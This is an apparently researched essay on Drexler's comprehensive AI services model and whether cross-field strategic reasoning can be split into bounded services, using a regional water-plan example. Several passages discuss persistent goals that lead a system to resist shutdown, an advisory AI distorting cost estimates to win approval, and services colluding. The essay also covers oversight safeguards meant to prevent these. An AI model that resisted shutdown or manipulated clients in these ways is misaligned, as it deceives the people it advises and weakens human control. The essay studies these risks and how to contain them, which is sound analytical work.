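# Can reasoning across many fields be delivered as a bounded AI service?

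## What is a bounded AI service, and why is reasoning across fields the hard case?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of what very capable AI might look like, proposed by Drexler (2019) in *Reframing Superintelligence*. It describes a large and growing collection of AI systems, each of which performs some task for a client, and some of which build new systems. Earlier writing had usually pictured a single generally intelligent machine that pursues its own goals. Drexler argued that the collection could do everything people might want such a machine to do, so people would have little reason to build one.

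Much work fits this services model easily. Translating a book or checking a proof, for example, has a clear start and ends with something to hand over. Other work at first seems to fit badly. Deciding where a research budget should go, or what a country should do about its ageing power stations, draws on several fields at once and seems to need a broad picture of the world, built up over years. If services cannot do this kind of work, they are not comprehensive, and general agents might still have a role.

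### Services, agents and episodes

An AI service is usually defined as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This definition follows from Drexler, who writes that services typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". He uses "service" much as software engineers do, for a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference entry on a discussion forum, has almost the same wording as the usual definition, and contrasts a service with a general AI agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

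An episode is one run of a system, from receiving a task to returning its result. Drexler's usual example is machine translation, where the episode ends once the system returns the translated text. The system has no goal beyond the text it was given, however good it becomes at translating.

The definition covers what a system delivers and what resources it may use, but not how it works inside. Drexler borrowed from software engineering the practice of separating what a component does from how it does it, so a service may be one enormous neural network or a coordinator that assigns work to dozens of smaller services.

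An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. Agents differ in how long and how freely they act, and an agent can also be a service. Software that drives a car to an address chooses thousands of actions, yet Drexler counts it as providing a service, and he expects the services model to produce many task-oriented agents. In commercial use, according to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), "agentic AI" refers in practice to a way of selling software as a service, in which the product takes several steps inside a firm's business processes.

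The important distinction is therefore whether a system's goals end with its task. A persistent goal is one that a system keeps pursuing after its assigned task has ended. An ambitious or vague goal need not be persistent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind and head of Microsoft AI, on the aspiration to build agents for "an ambiguous, open-ended, complex goal". A client could set such a goal on Monday and receive the finished work on Friday, after which the system would have nothing left to pursue.

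Persistent goals worry safety researchers because of an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2014, which he called instrumental convergence. He argued that the same few subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping one's goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A capable system with almost any long-range aim would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Drexler accepts the argument but says it applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration, because pursuing these subgoals would just waste resources in a task with a limited scope and an end date.

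He also relays an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A machine told to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware. The subject is very narrow, but "best possible" sets no limit on the effort.

### Five things that "bounded" can limit

Drexler mentions limits in many places but never sorts them into kinds. There are at least five kinds, and a system can stay within some while breaking others.

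The simplest bound is on running time. Each episode has a deadline, after which the system returns what it has. The deadline doesn't limit the period that the result covers, so a system could write a plan for the next thirty years in an afternoon.

Resources include computing power, money, data and access to tools. Drexler emphasises these because a system that developers optimise for low resource use as well as quality will tend to lose any activity that does not help with the task. The argument depends on giving resource use substantial weight in the optimisation, as he acknowledges.

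Memory kept between runs is separate from either. Digital systems store what they have learned separately, so an operator can run the same fixed copy many times, and each run will begin with no record of the others. Drexler recommends this arrangement as a guard against collusion, since it turns a long relationship into a series of one-off decisions. Other writers treat memory as part of what makes a system agentic. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which reviews 21 scholarly works, notes several that discuss long-term memory and learning from past interactions. But a system can have memory without having a lasting goal. For example, a translation system can store a client's preferred spellings and have no goal left once it has translated the page.

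Authority to act covers what a system may do to the world while it works, from returning a document to opening valves and signing contracts. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a guide to deciding when software should be an agent, treats a task's need to inspect, update or orchestrate external systems, rather than just produce content, as a reason to use one. It rules agents out where actions are irreversible or the stakes are high. Drexler's examples of such authority are software that drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future research system that runs experiments in particular laboratories. He grants that withholding authority only partly limits a system's effects, since a system that only gives advice still affects the world through the people who follow it.

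The remaining limit is the objective, which defines what counts as success and how much of it is enough. Drexler describes a learning system with full internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a company's shares falling and then crash a power grid. Even if its owner gave it only one week, a fixed computing budget and no memory of earlier runs, the grid would still be in danger. The objective is the limit that matters most for the question of persistent goals, and the hardest to check from outside.

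Researchers also use "bounded" in a technical sense that has little to do with any of these. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a rule π that takes the history so far, *h*, and a goal, ψ, and returns an action. Two numbers bound the agent's competence. The failure rate δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent may fall short of an optimal one, and the maximum depth *n* is the greatest goal complexity for which that guarantee holds. An agent with a tiny δ and a huge *n* would be very capable, and it could still be a service, because its goal is an input and the next client can supply a different one.

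### Breadth of knowledge

Drexler stresses that the definition of a service does not restrict how much the system knows. A good translator needs to understand sport, chemistry, jokes and human motives, so developers have good reason to train translation systems on text about everything, and the task is still translation. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also grade an agent's generality separately from the complexity of its goals. Their generality scale starts with systems that cannot do anything in any field and moves up through systems that master a single game to systems that master a family of related games.

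Many readers came away from the 2019 report with a narrower idea. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, describes the general impression as one model trained from scratch for each task in the economy. It also criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, the large systems that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. This seems a fair criticism of the report's forecast, but it doesn't affect the definition, because a foundation model that answers one request and stops is a service with unusually wide knowledge. Drexler has since included such systems in his account, writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role".

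Translation is a favorable example, however, because although it needs broad knowledge, a reader can usually judge the result a page at a time. Drexler himself calls it an open question how many other tasks are like this.

### Integration, and a region that needs water

Integration is reasoning in which a conclusion depends on how considerations from several fields affect one another. An almanac gathers facts from several fields but does not integrate them, because no entry would change if another did.

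Three kinds of work most clearly require integrating knowledge from different fields. Synthesis combines separate bodies of evidence into a single judgement. Choosing research directions means weighing existing knowledge, feasibility, cost and benefit. Drexler notes that judging competing biomedical research proposals requires considering both their technical merits and their costs and benefits to people. Strategic planning commits resources over time while circumstances and other people change in response. For strategy, Drexler proposes that AI systems suggest options and people choose among them.

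Suppose, for example, that a region has to plan its water supply for the next thirty years. It could build a reservoir, desalinate seawater, repair leaking pipes, raise prices or buy water rights from farmers, in any combination. It hires five specialists.

| Field | What the specialist can do alone | What the answer also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrology | Estimate river flow and groundwater under several climates | How much water the law lets each user draw, and how many users there will be |
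| Finance | Cost each project and the borrowing for it | How many households will share the bill, and whether price rises will survive an election |
| Law | Map existing rights, permits and duties to compensate | Which sources the plan uses, and whether the legislature would change the rules |
| Demography | Project births, deaths and migration | The price and reliability of water, which affect who moves in |
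| Politics | Gauge support for each measure | Who pays, and who loses water |

Each item in the middle column is ordinary expert work and would make a reasonable bounded task. The difficulty is in the right-hand column. Suppose the hydrologist finds that the river will fall short in the last decade and recommends a large reservoir. The financial analyst spreads its cost over the population the demographer projected and finds that bills would rise steeply. Steep bills would put off some of the families and firms in that projection, so each remaining customer would pay more and the region would need less water than the hydrologist assumed. A smaller reservoir might then be enough. It would flood fewer farms, which would change the compensation the lawyer has to allow for and the number of angry voters, and that in turn would change what price rise the council would dare to approve.

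Each of the five reports is sound on its own terms, but the plan they imply together is inconsistent. Someone still has to find a set of choices that are compatible with one another, and work out which uncertainties could make them incompatible. The population forecast might hardly matter while one court case about farmers' rights decides nearly everything, and no single specialist is in a position to notice this.

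In symbols, let *x*₁ to *x*₅ be the choices that fall to each field and *V* the value of the whole plan. If *V* were a sum of separate terms, *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*₅(*x*₅), and no choice restricted the others, the best plan would combine the best option from each specialist. Integration is needed when *V* cannot be split this way and the best *x*₁ changes with *x*₂. The specialists then cannot work in isolation, but they might still find the best plan by passing revised estimates back and forth or by reporting to a coordinator.

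### Two objections

One objection to the services model, the indivisibility objection, is that such exchanges are not enough and that integration cannot be split up. It concerns context, the information a model or worker has in view while working. On this view, only someone with all the relevant material in view together can see the important connections, and summaries passed between specialists lose the details that turn out to matter because their writers cannot know which details those are.

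The agency objection is that integrating many fields requires persistent goals. On this account, a good water planner stays with the region for decades, learns from its droughts, sticks to a plan when the council wavers and keeps looking for problems nobody asked about. A system able to do all this would be pursuing the region's water security as its own lasting goal.

The indivisibility objection does not imply the agency objection, though people often move from one to the other. Suppose the indivisibility objection is entirely right, and one mind-sized portion of work must take in the hydrology, finance, law, population and politics together. The region could then give every survey, budget, statute and poll to one very large system in a single context. The system works for a day, returns a plan with its reasons, and stops. It keeps no memory of the job, it cannot carry out the plan, and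 its objective was to produce a plan that met stated criteria by a stated date. All five limits hold. Apart from its computing cost, the system is large only in the breadth of its knowledge and inputs, which the definition never restricted. When the droughts come, the water authority can commission a fresh run, supply the old plan and the new measurements, and ask for a revision, so the authority and its files provide the continuity over thirty years.

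Conversely, splitting a job into small pieces does not guarantee that the whole lacks a persistent goal. A company can pursue a market for decades even if each clerk sees only a small part of the business. Drexler accepts that combinations of services could produce complex agent behaviour, up to that of a single general agent.

The two objections may be raised together partly because people are the only familiar example of good integrators, and people who have the broad picture also have memories, ambitions and careers. Drexler makes the related point that AI developers routinely separate learning from performance, which humans cannot easily do. This is a good reply to the claim that broad understanding logically requires persistent goals, but a weaker reply to the worry that training a system to plan well over decades would tend to produce such goals in practice, whatever the client intended.

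The agency objection would also do more damage than the indivisibility objection. If the indivisibility objection is right, the region could still have a bounded service, but it would be harder to inspect and would lack some of the services model's safeguards. Drexler relies on restricting what each component knows, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, and that control is impossible with one system that has all the information. If the agency objection is right, the region cannot get its plan from a service. It must either keep relying on people to integrate the fields or give control of its water to a system with aims that outlast the contract.

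## How does the services model propose to handle strategy and synthesis?

Drexler addresses the hard cases in several sections of the 2019 report, which together describe how the region in the water example could commission a thirty-year plan. The planning system would draw on knowledge of every relevant field and offer several plans. Its objective would give it no reason to push the region towards any of them, and people would choose among them.

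### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

Drexler's account begins with translation, a single task that can draw on broad knowledge. He treats the task as a function that takes one string of text and returns another. He describes a system that Google trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a successor that handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters (278 million) than the single-pair model. Researchers who examined the successor found that sentences with the same meaning had similar internal representations, whatever their language. The system had apparently learned something about meaning, while its task was still only to translate.

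Developers also didn't have to separate the knowledge by subject. In another Google design, a managing component picks a few small networks from a pool of thousands and sends them fragments of each sentence. The small networks specialized during training, without anyone assigning them subjects. Drexler expects a module for chemistry textbooks to improve if it can use models trained on mathematics, so he thinks the best boundaries between modules would be soft. The services model therefore doesn't require a hydrology service to be built without knowledge of finance.

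Drexler thinks the same combination could work for tasks as large as engineering a city's transport system. The knowledge probably does carry over, but translation has another advantage that planning lacks. Nobody had to write a formal specification of good translation, because the training examples, the objective and the resource limits defined it implicitly, and people had already translated millions of sentences. Very few regions have followed a water plan for thirty years, and none of them learned what the plans they rejected would have done. A planning service would need some other standard of success, and the dialogue, tests and menus he proposes are largely ways to supply one.

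### Advice that gains nothing from acceptance

Strategic advice produces results only if the client follows it, which creates a problem that translation doesn't have. If developers reward an advisory system for good results, they also reward it for persuading the client. Drexler expects that such a system would at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks.

His remedy is to optimise advice for the results it would have if the client accepted it. Let *p* be the probability that the client accepts a plan, *V* the value of carrying it out and *V*₀ the value of doing nothing. Optimising for results means maximising *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀, which rises with *p* whenever *V* is greater than *V*₀. Optimising for results given acceptance means maximising *V* alone, so *p* has no effect.

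Suppose a reservoir is worth 10 to the region and the council has a 30% chance of approving it. Pipe repairs are worth 6 and have a 90% chance, and doing nothing is worth 0. A system that maximises results would compare expected values of 3 and 5.4 and recommend the pipes. It could do better by recommending the reservoir and understating its cost enough to make approval likely. A system that maximises results given acceptance would compare 10 with 6 and recommend the reservoir, and it would gain nothing by misdescribing it.

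This works, but it protects only the client. If the water authority commissions the plan, the voters are part of the world the plan acts on, so the plan that would get the best results if the authority accepted it may include a very effective campaign to win them over.

How developers estimate *V* also matters. Suppose they score the system on outcomes for past clients who took its advice. Rich regions may do well with reservoirs for reasons unrelated to the advice, so the system could raise its score by steering poor regions away from reservoirs, again influencing who accepts. The remedy needs an estimate of what the plan would do for this particular client, which is harder to get than a record of past results.

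Drexler acknowledges a commercial weakness: developers compete, and if their success is measured by demand for a system's output, the most popular adviser may be the one whose advice is most appealing. He compares this with news stories that attract attention because they are false.

### From a conversation to a tested design

Drexler describes a planning service most fully for engineering design, which he uses as a concrete case of relating means to ends. A conversational interface turns the client's words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description. A second layer turns this into technical specifications and refines them with the client as the objectives become clearer. The core of the service then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including some so general that nobody would think to state them.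 A shared library stores new designs in an abstract, indexed form so that later projects can build on them.

In conversation, the region might first demand that taps never run dry and bills never double. The specification layer would have to determine how severe a drought the client has in mind and whether farmers' taps count. The core would then combine reservoirs, repairs, prices and water purchases into perhaps thousands of candidate plans. The library would keep the adopted plan and the closest alternatives, so a new run ten years later could start from them.

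According to Drexler, human engineers already organise design this way, and a single all-purpose agent would have to carry out the same steps out of sight. He expects real services to divide the work more finely, since designing an integrated circuit has little in common with designing an aircraft's structure. He says that designing systems out of diverse subsystems takes methods substantially different from both, so he treats it as a separate speciality with its own training, not something that emerges when specialists pool their reports.

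Most of the integration would have to happen in the simulation step. Engineers can simulate a wing using well-tested physics, but a simulator for water plans would have to predict how families respond to bills, how courts respond to farmers' claims and how the council responds to both, all at once. If it modelled each field correctly but separately, the inconsistent plan implied by the five specialists' reports would pass the simulation. Drexler's architecture shows where cross-field reasoning would happen, but it doesn't provide the simulator.

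### Finding a service for each task

A planner of this kind would call on many other services, so it needs a way to find the right one for each subtask. An orchestrator assigns work to other components and combines their results. For assigning work, Drexler suggests using embeddings, a common technique in neural networks. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a network gives to an item, such as a sentence or a product, so that similar items get similar lists. If developers train a system to embed tasks and services together, it can send each request to the service whose list is most similar to the request's.

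Drexler includes long-term planning among the capabilities the whole collection of services would provide. He pictures each service as a tile covering part of a space of possible tasks, with broader services as larger tiles. A request that falls in a gap goes to a service that builds new services, which takes longer and uses more resources the first time. Finding the right service for a request would take little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds on one processor, and Alibaba uses it to recommend products at the scale of billions of items and customers.

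He supports the tiling picture by arguing that people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because these subjects depend little on one another. He adds that the knowledge needed to coordinate them, for example to run a chemical plant, has only limited overlap with what each specialist uses.

That may well be true of a chemical plant, but it seems much less true of the water plan, where nearly everything one specialist needs to know is another specialist's result. Nearness in the task space also measures how similar two tasks are, not whether the result of one matters to the other. Forecasting river flow and forecasting a council election are very different tasks, yet each forecast may change how the region should respond to the other. An orchestrator could use embeddings to find a good hydrologist and a good pollster, but it would have to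 understand something of both subjects to know that the pollster needs the hydrologist's figures.

### Competing planners and a human choice

Drexler proposes that an AI service suggest strategic options and people choose among them. He argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, and people have time to choose because quality matters more than speed in strategic planning. A strategy that people choose slowly can still allow fast action. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an immediate counterstrike.

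Drexler would have the service select options by Pareto criteria. It would drop every plan that another plan beats on every criterion the client cares about, and show the client the remaining, Pareto-optimal plans with their projected costs, benefits and risks. He prefers this to a single score because people's preferences may not reduce to any known or consistent formula.

In 2023 Drexler generalised the scheme into the open agency model, where "agency" means an organisation. Generative models receive the goal as a prompt and produce many different plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and people use their advice to choose one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results and prompt revisions. Most of the plans are discarded, and these have no effect because the planners cannot act. Drexler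 thinks the pattern suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, and notes that people already use AI this way to plan their travel.

Drexler noted that the architecture describes roles, and that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The 2019 report mostly divides work by subject, as a university does. The open agency model divides it into proposing, judging, acting and checking, so each planner could be a single large system that takes in all the region's material at once. If integration turns out to be indivisible, that would be a minor problem for the open agency model, though a serious one for an organisation with one specialist per field.

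The reply gives up one safeguard, however, because if a planner needs the whole picture, its knowledge cannot be restricted. The open agency model would have to rely more on its other safeguards, mainly critics with different training and the separation between planning and acting.

The services model would also rely on people being able to read the plans. In a later comment, Drexler wrote that interpretability matters for proposals but less for the processes that develop them. He saw strong advantages in letting systems communicate in embeddings instead of words, and thought it unwise to depend on translating those messages. This seems reasonable for judging a single plan, which the client can check on its merits, but the client could not easily find out why the planners never proposed something else.

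*The Open Agency Model* (2023) also claims that an agency's goals are easy to change, because its planners receive them as prompts. A commenter on LessWrong replied that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts and are notoriously hard to redirect. The commenter wanted an analysis of concrete architectures. That seems right, because an organisation may not rewrite a planner's prompt even when it can.

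His most recent restatement, the newsletter essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the same structure. Competing models generate plans and criticise each other's, people choose with the help of AI systems that point out problems and clarify trade-offs, and specialised systems carry out bounded pieces of the work. The essay supports this structure with the example of spaceflight, where no single person understands a whole spacecraft and no single agent controls the project, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. The example works well for complexity but less well for strategy, because everyone involved can agree on whether a spacecraft has reached the Moon, while the people of the region would not agree so easily on whether a water plan had succeeded.

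*Framework for a Hypercapable World* is itself a small example of commissioned synthesis. Drexler says he had Claude, Anthropic's language model, pick out and summarise the central ideas from the 27 articles in his series, then directed revisions and edited the result. He was unusually well placed to judge the summary because he had written all the articles.

### How long would the menu be?

The scheme depends on a menu short enough for people to use. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans and scores each on *k* criteria, and the scores are random and independent. Let *M*(*n*, *k*) be the expected number of plans, out of *n*, that no other plan beats on every criterion. With one criterion, only the best plan is unbeaten, so *M*(*n*, 1) = 1.

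For more criteria, line the plans up from best to worst on the last criterion. The plan in position *i* can lose only to the *i* − 1 plans ahead of it, because it beats everything behind it on that criterion. It therefore survives if none of those plans beats it on all of the other *k* − 1 criteria. The first *i* plans contain *M*(*i*, *k* − 1) survivors on those criteria on average, and each of the *i* plans is equally likely to be one, so the chance is *M*(*i*, *k* − 1)/*i*. Adding up the positions gives

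*M*(*n*, *k*) = *M*(1, *k* − 1)/1 + *M*(2, *k* − 1)/2 + … + *M*(*n*, *k* − 1)/*n*.

The same relation follows from a theorem in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009), which uses it to estimate how much work such algorithms must do. For two criteria, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

| Number of criteria | Expected number of plans left, out of 1,000 |
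|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 999 |

With two or three criteria, the menu is manageable. With five, which is what the region would have if each field supplied just one, the client gets 157 of the 1,000 plans. With twenty, the procedure should rule out only about one plan, because the chance that one plan beats another on all twenty criteria is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, and 1,000 plans make just under a million ordered pairs. Ilienko and Jin (2026) prove the general result in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. The procedure rules out only a handful of plans when the number of criteria is about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of plans, which comes to 20 for 1,000 plans. Well beyond that point, it almost certainly rules out nothing.

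Better planners don't solve this problem, because a system that produced a million random plans instead of 1,000 would lengthen the five-criterion menu from 157 plans to about 1,880.

Real scores are not independent, and the direction of the error depends on how they are related. If cheap plans also tend to be popular, one plan beats another more often and the menu shrinks. If every gain in reliability costs money, the menu grows. If two criteria are exactly opposed, no plan beats any other and all 1,000 stay. I expect strategic choices to be closer to the case where gains cost money, since a competent planner has little reason to propose plans that are bad at everything.

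A plan on the menu also isn't necessarily good. The cheapest plan always stays on the menu, however badly it does on other criteria, because no other plan beats it on cost. For the region, the cheapest plan is probably to do nothing and let the river run short.

Someone therefore has to narrow the list of plans, which means deciding how much reliability is worth a given rise in bills or a given number of flooded farms. The planner has already accounted for how the fields affect one another in predicting what each plan would do, but whoever weighs the predicted effects takes on part of the integration. If the client does this, it takes on much of the work it hired a service to do. If an AI adviser does it, the adviser has in effect made most of the decision, even if officials formally keep their authority.

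### Critics and models of approval

Drexler would probably reply that the client never sees the menu in this raw form. His 2019 report pairs the systems that propose plans with diverse critics, and it would add models that predict what people would approve of. Developers could train these models on the huge record of human reactions in news, law, fiction and philosophy. In the design architecture, the models keep the service from overlooking important concerns and drop options whose predictable side effects people would find unacceptable. The system would also ask clients about their preferences as it explained the options. Drexler suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make a gut choice.

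Critics shorten the menu of plans less than one might expect. Suppose they find disqualifying faults in nine out of ten plans, and that these faults are unrelated to the plans' scores. Of the 100 plans left, about 44 would be on the menu because no other remaining plan beats them on all five criteria. The menu shrinks from 157 plans to 44, a drop of less than three quarters, because removing a plan also brings back any plans that only it had beaten. Critics are still useful, since those 44 plans would be much sounder than the original 157.

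Minimum standards shrink the menu more. If the client refuses any plan that scores below the median on any of the five criteria, only about one plan in 32 qualifies, and the expected menu drops from 157 plans to about 20. This is the best version of the reply, because an approval model could plausibly set many of those standards without asking the client. For example, hardly anyone would accept a plan that left a town without drinking water for a month.

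This approach works when people would set the standard for each criterion without looking at the others. But the council might accept steep bills if no farms flooded and refuse the same bills if many did. The standard for bills then depends on how many farms flood, so setting it takes the cross-field judgement that the menu was supposed to leave to people.

Questioning the client has a similar limit. If the client always traded one criterion for another at the same rate, four exchange rates would be enough to rank all 157 plans on five criteria, and a good interviewer could learn them in an afternoon. But extra reliability is probably worth more to a region that expects to double in size, so the rates change from plan to plan and the interviewer needs many more answers.

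Drexler concedes that the criteria for approving an AI's actions may be "intractable" for tasks that could affect people's lives widely, though they may be fairly simple for a self-driving car. Strategic planning is one of those tasks. He also points out that a model of approval predicts how people would react to an outcome, not whether the outcome will happen, so it may miss harms that the planner failed to foresee.

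He also says that broad models of approval must account for disagreement among people. A model could accurately predict that farmers would hate the large reservoir and that most townspeople would welcome it. To rank the plans, it would still need a rule for combining these reactions, and somebody would have to choose that rule.

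## Why might reasoning across fields resist being split up?

Ranking the region's plans and drafting a good one both take judgement that spans every field. Critics of the services model doubt that separate services could do either job well by sending one another reports. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He gave the essay itself as one example of work that is hard to split up this way.

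To write his essay about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep a general impression of them in mind most of the time. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the work of understanding such ideas, or how a single service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay. A writer draws on that understanding in nearly every sentence, so a summary handed over at the start would leave many later questions unanswered.

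Ngo accepts that a very capable system might consist of modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate. He expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to outcompete systems built to meet that requirement, because people aren't clever enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like. As evidence, he cited end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once on the final result. In 2019 it was already beating other approaches, even on fairly simple tasks. Dropping the requirement, however, would make the word "service" meaningless. Ngo points out that each lobe of a human brain does useful computation, but describing a dangerous person as four services wouldn't make anyone feel safer.

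He also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Many services might therefore need nearly the same abilities, and merging them would save resources. This has largely happened with foundation models, but it barely weakens the services model, which never limited what a service may know. The argument about interfaces is a stronger objection, because several of Drexler's safeguards depend on people knowing what each component is for and what it has been told.

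### Are the links between fields sparse?

Developers have trained single language models on text about nearly everything, and the same model can discuss travel, write code and summarise a court judgment. This weakens part of Drexler's argument in his 2019 report, where he asked what it would even mean to train a general system end to end. He pointed out that a system that converses, drives and does AI research has many different inputs, outputs and objectives, and that researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar video games.

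His positive case for components has held up better. He argues that a system learns a subject best by studying it in depth, outside any single application, and can then use what it learned in many. For example, a driving system trained only on roads may never learn how children chase balls, because children rarely do this on roads but do it constantly in playgrounds. It would do better to consult a component that has learned about people in general. He adds that distinct components can still be deeply integrated in their algorithms and internal representations, which gives Ngo much of what he asked for.

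Drexler went further in correspondence with another critic. He argued that a set of services should be able to use whatever mechanism integrates knowledge inside one opaque agent, since the services could exchange learned embeddings or do some of their training together. The critic replied that this would make the services harder to tell apart and their messages harder to read, so the safety advantages would shrink as the integration improved. That seems right. Services can probably match a single system by becoming more like one, but that removes some of the reason for preferring them.

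He also replied that direct links between distant skills such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning are likely to be sparse, and that this is due to the structure of the tasks rather than the limits of human minds. The critic suspected that people see few links because so few people know two distant fields well, and mentioned academics who carry ideas from one discipline into another and achieve things that more experienced specialists could not.

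Neither had a measurement. But even if Drexler is right about skills in general, links could be very sparse on average and still be dense in nearly every case where someone needs integration, as they are in the water plan.

### Anything may bear on anything

The playground example also shows a harder problem, which is that somebody had to realise that knowledge about playgrounds matters on roads. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general reason to doubt that anyone can list such connections in advance.

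In *Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) described a mental module as a system that is specialised for one kind of content, largely innate and computationally autonomous, and he allowed that modularity comes in degrees. Perhaps a module's most important property is what he called informational encapsulation, meaning that it can use only a limited part of what the whole mind knows. In the usual example, two lines in an illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal, because the visual system cannot use the measurement.

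He thought this picture fitted perception and language well but thought badly. By analogy with how scientists test theories, he attributed two properties to central thought. It is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may be relevant to any question. It is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that people judge a belief partly by how coherent their whole system of beliefs is with it included.

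Both properties would cause problems for the region's specialists. Isotropy makes it hard to know which findings to send to whom. A botanist who studies old trees can infer past droughts from the width of their rings, which may be the best evidence on how often the river will fail, but a hydrologist who has never heard of the method will not request the data. The Quinean property makes it hard to score the result. The region might accept a gloomy forecast because it explains the well levels, the farm sales and the falling school rolls more simply than any rival does. That simplicity depends on all the evidence together, so a worker with only one piece cannot assess it.

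Fodor notes that one can never tell from a system's inputs and outputs whether it is one primitive device or built from simpler ones, and that computations of any complexity reduce to combinations of a few basic operations. In that sense every computation can be divided, and Fodor did not claim that thought is an exception. The dispute is about whether each part can work with only a small share of the information, and whether people can say what each part is doing.

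Isotropy means only that any fact may matter, so the links between facts could still be sparse, and machines could search for them. Among 1,000 findings there are 499,500 pairs, and asking a service whether each pair is connected is a bounded task that an operator could afford. But some connections need three findings at once, and there are about 166 million triples. The tree rings, for instance, might matter to the budget only if a court also rules that farmers keep their rights in a drought.

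Fodor wrote that cognitive science had made almost no progress on thought, perhaps because thought is not modular, and modular systems may be the only ones that scientists have any serious hope of understanding. Engineers have since built systems that reason about almost anything without first understanding how thought works, but those systems may be hard to inspect for the reason Fodor gave.

### Modules that can consult anything

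Other theorists rejected the contrast between perception and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes how the idea of modules spread to the high-level systems responsible for reasoning, planning and decision making. The philosopher Peter Carruthers is a leading defender of this view, known as massive modularity, although his *Moderately massive modularity* describes the mind as massively but by no means wholly modular.

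In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers bases his account of what a module is on three main arguments. The first is that biological systems generally consist of parts with separate functions. The second is that animals seem to have distinct learning systems for distinct problems. The third is that thought has to be computationally tractable, because a mind that checked every belief before reaching each conclusion would never finish.

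The argument from tractability is a weaker answer to Fodor than it first seems. People often decide by simple rules that stop after one or two facts, such as guessing that the larger of two cities is the one they have heard of. Such a rule is quick even if any fact in the mind could be the one it uses. In *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008), Carruthers accepts that these rules undermine one of the main arguments for massive modularity as philosophers generally understand it. He keeps the thesis by no longer requiring modules to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Roughly, a module may draw on anything in the mind, as long as it uses only a little at a time.

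This picture is useful for the services model, but it would support giving every service the region's entire archive and a limit on how much to read, rather than Drexler's safeguard of restricting what each component knows. The modules it describes also evolved inside one brain and learned to work together over a lifetime, so it is indirect evidence about components that an engineer designs separately.

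### Simon's clicking safe

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses the example of a safe to show how a problem's structure affects the work needed to solve it. The safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief will need about 500, because the thief can set each dial separately.

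How easily a task splits up depends more on being able to check each part before the rest is finished than on the number of parts. Translators can do something close to this with each page. A hydrologist planning a reservoir for a region can't tell whether its size is right until somebody has settled the prices, the population and the law.

Simon illustrated a related point with two imaginary watchmakers who are often interrupted by phone calls. One has to start his watch again after each interruption. The other builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses only a few minutes' work. For a watch with 1,000 parts and a 1% chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimated that the first man takes about 4,000 times as long. Similarly, a service whose episodes end on a deadline can do long projects only if the partial results it leaves behind are stable enough to build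 on.

Most real systems lie between a safe whose dials each click at the right setting and one that gives no such clue, and Simon called many of them nearly decomposable. He described a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Neighbouring cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 100, while cubicles in different rooms do so at a rate of 1 or 2. Within hours, each room settles at its own temperature almost independently of the others. Over days, the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict temperatures throughout the building.

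If fields interact only weakly, like rooms in a building, specialists can work separately and exchange a few summary figures. Simon conceded that this property, near-decomposability, is a strong one that vanishingly few conceivable systems have. He argued that it is nonetheless common in nature and society, where systems whose variables all influence one another about equally are much rarer. A later journal introduction to his paper, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, notes that real systems have cross-cutting connections and that Simon hopes these matter less. For policy questions, "hope" seems a fair word. Simon's best economic example is that the prices of most goods depend on only a few other goods, but household consumption is an exception because it is strongly linked to nearly every industry.

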